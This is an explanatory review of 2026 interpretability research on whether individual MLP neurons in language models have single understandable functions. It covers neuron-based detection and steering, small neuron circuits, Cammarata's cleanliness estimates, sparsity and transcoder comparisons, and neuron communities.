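Dravid and colleagues used one of the recurring neurons they found to pick JavaScript functions out of a collection in six programming languages. The neuron is in layer 16 of Pythia-6.9B and responds to JavaScript. They scored each function by the neuron's average activation and kept the highest-scoring ones, which gave an F1 score of 0.98. (F1 combines precision with the share of all JavaScript functions found, and 1 is perfect.) Choosing functions at random scored 0.06, and a non-recurring neuron that also responds to JavaScript scored 0.09. Asking the same model to name each function's language also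 scored 0.98 but took twice as long, because that requires running every layer, while the neuron is only halfway through the model.

Steering adds a multiple of the neuron's output vector to the residual stream, so its effect depends on how later layers respond to that vector. Unlike detection, it doesn't depend on the neuron's own activation, so the output vector of a neuron with a d′ of zero for every feature anyone has thought of could still work very well for steering. In a companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the token "John" in two unrelated settings, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the other about who wrote the fourth Gospel. An automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention the name.

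What a unit responds to can therefore be a poor guide to whether it is useful for steering. Researchers writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's site for interpretability research, tested this with learned features rather than neurons. They collected ten groups of three to five features with similar-looking descriptions, such as several that seemed related to the colour blue. On a given prompt, such as a question about the colour of a sapphire, only one feature in each group had a steering effect.

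Successful steering also needs a baseline for comparison, because a strong enough push on almost any part of a model may do something striking. *Neuron Persona Library* provides one for Qwen3-8B by pushing each of the model's 442,368 MLP neurons up and then down, one at a time, and asking "Who are you?" The model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI in 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or about 4%. For example, it said it was a smallpox virus when one neuron in layer 7 was pushed up.

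At full strength, the added vector was 1.25 times as long as a typical residual stream vector at that layer, and it was reduced only if the reply became incoherent. With steering this strong, it isn't unusual to try a few hundred neurons and find one that makes the model claim to be a pirate. The result doesn't mean that 4% of neurons store identities.

The effect of a steering vector can also depend on its strength. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a model towards a different task at each of four strengths. He also found pairs of vectors that each steer well towards one task but steer towards an unrelated task when added together. He trained these vectors to behave this way, so ordinary output vectors may behave more simply. Still, a neuron that makes a model more polite at one strength may do something else at another,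 so it is sensible to test several strengths.

Even reliable steering doesn't show that a neuron matters in normal use, because researchers can set its activation far above its usual range. Suppose each unit of a neuron's activation adds 0.02 to the logit of "Sacramento", and the activation never exceeds 3 on ordinary text. Removing the neuron would then subtract at most 0.06 logits, which would have no visible effect. Setting its activation to 100 would add 2 logits, if the effect stays proportional, and multiply the odds of "Sacramento" by about 7.

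Other neurons may carry the same information. When Shone and Dunlap tried to make models get a fact wrong, they usually had to change many neurons, and most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact.

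## Are most neurons in current language models clean?

A neuron is informally called "clean" if it has one understandable job. In 2023 most interpretability researchers thought that most neurons in language models were not clean. By the end of 2026 several groups were arguing that most are, at least in their strongest activations. The two sides often disagree about what counts as one job rather than about what the neurons do.

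### Why researchers gave up on neurons

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, studied a language model with a single layer of 512 MLP neurons. One of its neurons responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They trained sparse autoencoders on 8 billion samples of the layer's activations and focused on one with 4,096 learned features, eight for every neuron. They argued that the typical feature was interpretable, while the typical neuron wasn't.

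Nick Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, recalls two figures from that year. The median neuron in the one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. In a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI, which used a language model to explain neurons, about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by the most generous measure. Many researchers switched to sparse autoencoders, and later to transcoders. A transcoder is a second network trained to imitate a whole MLP block using many units, only a few of which are active at a time.

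Bricken and colleagues also tried to train models with clean neurons from the start. They made the activations sparse, in the extreme case letting only one neuron be active at a time, which rules out superposition. The neurons were still polysemantic, and a calculation with a single on-or-off neuron suggests why. Suppose four equally common features, A to D, occur one at a time, and each is followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model gets A right but has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3, or 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, but the average loss falls to ln 2, or 0.69, so training favours the polysemantic neuron.

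With groups of equal size, that neuron's Cohen's d is 2 for "A" and infinite for "A or B". It also has no weak activations, so a layer can be as sparse as possible and still contain neurons that respond to two unrelated features.

A more recent attempt to build in sparsity went better. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a model that keeps only its largest activations. A language model described each of 100 random neurons from the neuron's top examples, then used the description to sort 20 new passages, half of which activated the neuron. It was right 86.6% of the time, 43% better than for an ordinary model with the same loss, which implies a score of about 61% for the ordinary model. Guessing would give 50%. This is some evidence that ordinary neurons are not clean, though it comes from one comparison and one way of writing descriptions.

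### Small circuits made of neurons

The case for returning to neurons began with circuits, small sets of units that can reproduce a behaviour alone. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the neurons that make Llama 3.1 8B continue "The parents" with "are" and "The parent" with "is". To test a candidate set, they replaced every other neuron's activation with its average and checked whether the margin between the two verbs survived. They also removed the set to see whether the margin disappeared. A set of about 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons passed both tests almost perfectly. Circuits built from sparse autoencoder features were no smaller for the same performance.

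Earlier comparisons favoured learned features partly because they used the coordinates of the MLP block's output instead of the neurons' activations. That output is the sum of all the neurons' output vectors, and its coordinates belong to the residual stream, so they needn't mean anything individually. Switching to the activations made the neuron circuits about 100 times smaller. A better attribution method, which estimates a neuron's effect by replacing the network's nonlinear steps with linear approximations, closed the rest of the gap between neurons and learned features.

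Arora and colleagues then traced how the chat version of the model finds the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 neurons with high attribution scores and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, which fell into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". For five of the six groups, scaling the activations up or down changed the model's top answer as expected from the group's label. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name another state's capital. In most of 50 similar questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

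These experiments show that a few neurons can account for a narrow behaviour, but not that each neuron has only one function. A neuron that affects whether the model writes "is" or "are" could do something quite different in computer code, and tests on sentences about parents wouldn't reveal it. In the Dallas example, neurons were selected only if they had meaningful descriptions, so the 23 selected provide little evidence about the other 234.

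### Cammarata's estimates

Cammarata, now at the AI company Goodfire, estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neuron "poles" do mainly one thing, though many also have minor, related offshoots. Roughly 7% do two related things, and he doesn't yet understand the remaining 2–4%. He counts the positive and negative activations of a gated neuron as separate poles, so a neuron that does one thing for each sign counts as two clean poles. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

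He attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron gains new triggers during training that develop from its earlier ones. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would probably call it polysemantic. Under superposition, by contrast, a neuron's triggers needn't be related, so you can infer almost nothing about the others from one of them.

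The most direct evidence comes from InceptionV1, the image classifier in which researchers first described superposition. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with later improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and found 99–100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller versions had neurons for broader categories, such as one for many kinds of car, while the larger ones had separate neurons for particular cars. If a lack of space made neurons mix features arbitrarily, the smallest networks should have had the most mixing.

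This is better evidence than a survey of neurons in already trained networks, because Cammarata changed the architecture and observed the effect. It still relies on his judgement of what is easy to interpret, and image classifiers may differ from language models. Most of the toy networks that Elhage and colleagues used to study superposition had independent features, so they had no families of related features to merge.

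Cammarata also rejects the two classic examples from *Zoom In*, a paper he co-wrote. In one, a car feature seemed to spread over several dog neurons in the next layer. He now says that no later neuron uses that combination and that, to his knowledge, nobody has published a second circuit with the same structure. The other example was a neuron for cats and cars. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report on the essay, he now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape common to both.

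Olah and colleagues had concluded the opposite from images generated to excite the neuron. A signal-to-noise ratio could help test the two interpretations, using V shapes that belong to neither cats nor cars, and pictures of cats and cars that don't show the V. If Cammarata is right, the neuron's d′ for "V shape" should be clearly higher than its d′ for "cat or car".

Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on how weak an activation has to be before one ignores it, on the layer, and on what one counts as a single thing. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines, and a neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats. Some neurons appeared to have extra functions only because the labelling tool looked just at the preceding text, and so missed that the *Titanic* neuron was often predicting the word "boat". Looking only at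 strong activations in smaller samples, Cammarata estimates that closer to 97% of neurons aren't arbitrary mixtures. He doubts that a single score matters much and says he included one because early readers wanted a number.

The news report also quotes sceptics. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of how a top model works.

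### Can a model do without its weak activations?

A month after the essay, Goodfire published a more technical companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The study examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLP blocks called experts. When the researchers kept the strongest 7.8% of the activations in the chosen experts on each token and set the rest to zero, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

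Tigges and colleagues tested whether the model depends on small activations, which make up much of the noise in a signal-to-noise ratio. If it doesn't, a researcher could treat them as noise that doesn't affect the model, even though they lower the neuron's score as a detector. Neither Cammarata nor Tigges and colleagues calculated the ratio.

A 2.9% rise in average loss can come from severe damage to a few tokens. If the original loss was 2 per token, it rose by 0.058, which would hardly matter if spread evenly. If the whole rise fell on one token in 100, the loss on those tokens would rise by 5.8, and the model would give the correct token about 1/330 of its previous probability. Similarly, the overall accuracy of image classifiers did not show the loss of particular classes.

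Being kept after the removal also isn't evidence of a high d′, because the removal compares a neuron's activation with those of other neurons on the same token, not with the neuron's own usual range. A neuron that detects its feature perfectly but always has small activations would be set to zero on every token, while a neuron like K from the previous section, with a large and nearly constant activation, would always be kept.

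Tigges and colleagues counted a neuron's roles by tracing which earlier neurons drive it and which later neurons use its output, then grouping these patterns into "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. One neuron for Colorado, for example, also has a rare mode for tornadoes. This method is closer to testing whether a neuron has a single causal role than to testing what it detects, and it could count two topics as one mode if they pass through the same connections. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

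They also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons and tested the descriptions in three ways:

- A judge model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- A model simulated the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting these in place of the real ones undid 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, as a share of the most that could be undone.
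- A model wrote new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The third test is perhaps the most impressive, because a vague or wrong description would be unlikely to lead to record activations. The 95% figure is easier to overrate, because even an imprecise description such as "about ships" would separate the *Titanic* neuron's passages from random text. Also, if a neuron fires strongly in one passage in 1,000 and the judge is wrong about 5% of both the firing and the non-firing passages, the neuron will fire strongly in only about 2% of the passages the judge flags.

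Tigges and colleagues found that most of a neuron's influence comes from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. This seems to conflict with Oikarinen and Weng's finding that the strongest 10% of activations accounted for only 31% of a neuron's effect in ResNet-50. But Oikarinen and Weng added up the sizes of all changes, helpful and harmful, so small random changes that would cancel in an average still counted. The networks are also very different. Running the same calculation on both would show how much of the difference comes from the networks rather than the method.

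### What learned features share with neurons

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) provides some of the best evidence on both sides. It uses an automated test that treats a unit as monosemantic if a judge can tell texts that activate it from other texts. Neurons in Gemma 3 4B scored about as well as transcoder features when the test used only the strongest activations. Sampling from the whole range of activations lowered both scores, but the neurons' fell noticeably further.

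Many of the transcoder features closely matched single neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared each feature's input and output weights with those of every neuron in the layer, and called a feature a "neuron feature" if it closely matched one of them. In late layers of Gemma 3 models, neuron features accounted for 58% of all feature activations in the smallest model and 83% in the largest. They were much rarer in early layers of most models, perhaps because the neurons there are more polysemantic.

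Neuron features also made up a large share of the features that reappeared when the researchers retrained a transcoder from a different random start. With 32,000 features, about 9,800 reappeared in the second run, and 78% of these were neuron features. With a million features, only about 22,000 reappeared, and 48% were neuron features. This is a good reason to take neurons seriously, because a feature that depends on the random start may not reflect what the original model does.

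Neurons did much worse on narrow concepts. For 1,500 two-word phrases, the text that most activated each neuron chosen as a detector contained the target phrase in close to 0% of cases, compared with 75.6% for the chosen transcoder features. The neurons still had a high average AUC of 0.988, which would correspond to a d′ of about 3.2 if it came from one normally distributed activation. The AUC was high because the neurons were more active on the phrase than on most other text, even though some other text activated them more. In one mixture-of-experts model, Gemma 4 26B A4B, the text that most activated the neurons contained the target phrase in 20.1% of cases.

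Shabalin and Piotrowski also found a clear case of mixed neurons. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", it activates three polysemantic neurons in layer 22 and no neuron for red alone. Transcoder features that combine two to four neurons represent red more cleanly. The model may therefore use the combination, but the researchers aren't sure.

### Judging neurons by what they add

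Shone, an Anthropic Fellow, and Dunlap, of Anthropic, studied what the neurons output rather than what activates them. They used the J-lens to translate output vectors into words. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* describes this technique as applying the Jacobian, which estimates how a small change at one layer alters the last layer, and then the model's usual conversion into token scores. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of them.

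Judged by its effect on the output, the neuron that promotes "John" for both the password cracker and the Gospel has one function, even though the two subjects are unrelated. It is polysemantic if judged by what activates it, and the Gospel then counts as noise when measuring its d′ for password cracking. Both descriptions are correct, but the first is more useful for predicting what the neuron does to the output, and the second for using the neuron as a detector.

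The 1% can't be compared directly with Cammarata's 90% because it is a share of sampled cases, not of neurons, and it counts only concepts that the neuron adds together. It therefore leaves out the case where a gated neuron promotes one concept when its activation is positive and an unrelated one when it is negative, since the neuron never promotes both at once.

### Bigger models, routers and unusual text

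All of Goodfire's sparsity figures come from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) ran a similar test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token. In all four families of dense models, which use every neuron on every token, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number of them. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%.

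| Family | Sizes compared | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models, the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed grew roughly as the total to the power 0.84. Dravid and colleagues found a similar pattern for neurons that recur across models. As models grow, the number of these neurons increases, but their share of the total falls.

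Needing more neurons doesn't make each one less clean, but it does make a complete account of a prediction longer, since each of the 286,000 neurons has to be explained. This count is compatible with the 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues needed, because the two tests differed. Their circuit had to preserve only the difference between two verbs, with every other neuron held at its average, while inneratom-ai had to preserve predictions in general with the other neurons at zero.

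The 7.8% that Goodfire's test kept is also lower than any figure for the whole model. Besides the experts its router chooses, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. With the shared expert's neurons included, Goodfire's rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, the model needed 12% to stay within the same rise in loss.

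The router can make neurons look selective too. Suppose 5% of all tokens are French, but half of the tokens one expert receives are French. If a neuron in that expert fires at random, half of its activations will be on French text, ten times the share of French in all tokens, although its d′ for French among the tokens it receives is zero. inneratom-ai measured selectivity by how few distinct tokens account for a neuron's strongest activations, and expert neurons looked unusually selective. In two mixture-of-experts models, they then grouped the same tokens with k-means, a standard clustering method, instead of the router. The neurons looked almost as selective, which means that much of their apparent selectivity came from grouping the tokens.

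The neuron's selectivity can still reveal something about the text, because when the model runs, the neuron stays silent on tokens that go to other experts. But the router makes that distinction, not the neuron. The result may not apply to Goodfire's model, since inneratom-ai hadn't repeated the check on it and its routing depends much less on the token itself.

Another objection concerns the test data. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which prompts and documents Goodfire used, because interpretability is partly meant to predict how models behave in unfamiliar situations. They suggest trying random strings of words, patterns the model must learn from the prompt, system prompts, jailbreaks and "glitch tokens", which are rare tokens that provoke odd behaviour. Bolukbasi and colleagues' work on BERT supports this concern, because they found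 that the same neuron showed different patterns in different collections of text. Goodfire's generated passages go beyond the 10-billion-token collection, but the agents used the descriptions as a guide when writing them, so the passages may well miss whatever the descriptions leave out.

### Groups of neurons with one job

Even if single neurons are clean, they may not be the most useful units. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, another Goodfire study, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched Llama-3.1-8B for groups of neurons that work together. They estimated each neuron's influence on the predicted next token by multiplying activation by gradient, and selected the five most influential neurons in each layer for each of 10 million prompts. They linked neurons that were selected together more often than their separate frequencies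 would predict, then used an algorithm to divide the resulting network into groups of up to 128.

They then tested the groups on new prompts. Removing a group had to change the prediction substantially. Keeping the group while removing almost all of the other neurons in the same layers had to preserve it. Removing the group along with those other neurons also had to change the prediction, to rule out layers that didn't matter in the first place. (A few neurons that are important on a large share of prompts stayed on throughout.)

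One group of six neurons in six layers makes the model follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. Removing all six produced a median KL divergence of 4.99, a very large change. The divergence was only 0.053 when the six were kept along with four always-on neurons, out of 86,016 neurons in those layers. On prompts that passed the tests, removing any one of the six made almost no difference. The strongest neuron could produce most of the effect by itself, but the others could replace it. Other groups are less redundant. In one that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

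For 10.3% of new prompts, at least one group passed the tests in at least one layer, compared with 3% for random groups. Only 3.3% of prompts had a group that passed across 12 or more layers, so these groups still don't cover most of what the model does. Shilov and colleagues looked only at the last token of each prompt and assigned each neuron to one group at a time, so they may have missed many groups. The groups they found often have simple functions. A language model labelled a subset of them, classifying 42% as completing common phrases and 20% as mainly suppressing particular tokens.

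### Facts and definitions

Whether a neuron counts as clean can depend heavily on the definition, as Cammarata's *Titanic* neuron shows. Suppose its activation is 10 on texts about the *Titanic*, which are 1 in 1,000, 3 on texts about other sea voyages, which are 20 in 1,000, and zero on everything else. Cohen's d between *Titanic* texts and all other texts is then about 33, with groups of equal size. But only about 5% of the texts that activate the neuron are about the *Titanic*, and they provide only 14% of its total activation.

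If the other voyages were replaced with tax returns, the d for "*Titanic*" would still be 33, and the other two figures wouldn't change either. Someone who counts only strong activations would call both versions of the neuron clean. Someone who counts every activation but allows related concepts would accept only the version with voyages, and someone who wants one narrow concept would reject both. The signal-to-noise ratio can't resolve this disagreement, because it doesn't measure whether the other things that activate a neuron are related to the feature.

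The two sides agree on more facts than their titles suggest. Cammarata says that neurons also activate weakly for related things, and Shabalin and Piotrowski find that neurons become harder to interpret as one includes more of their activation range. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic. inneratom-ai confirm that models can do without most of their activations, although the share is smaller in dense models.

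Cammarata's account predicts that the things that share a neuron are related more often than chance would produce, while superposition predicts that they mostly aren't. One could test this by giving judges pairs of triggers, some from the same neuron and some from different neurons, without telling them which is which. The test would also need to include random directions for comparison, because in BERT they looked as coherent as neurons did. inneratom-ai plans a labelling study to test the 90% figure.

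It is also unclear what the weak activations do on unusual text or the rare tokens where removing them hurts most. If they matter there, a description of the strong activations would be least reliable in the situations testingthewaters worries about.

Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% could both be roughly right. Cammarata estimates how many neurons have a recognisable function, while Hilton is talking about how much of a model's workings anyone understands. A person could label every neuron in the Dallas example and still not know how the model combines 257 of them to reach "Austin".
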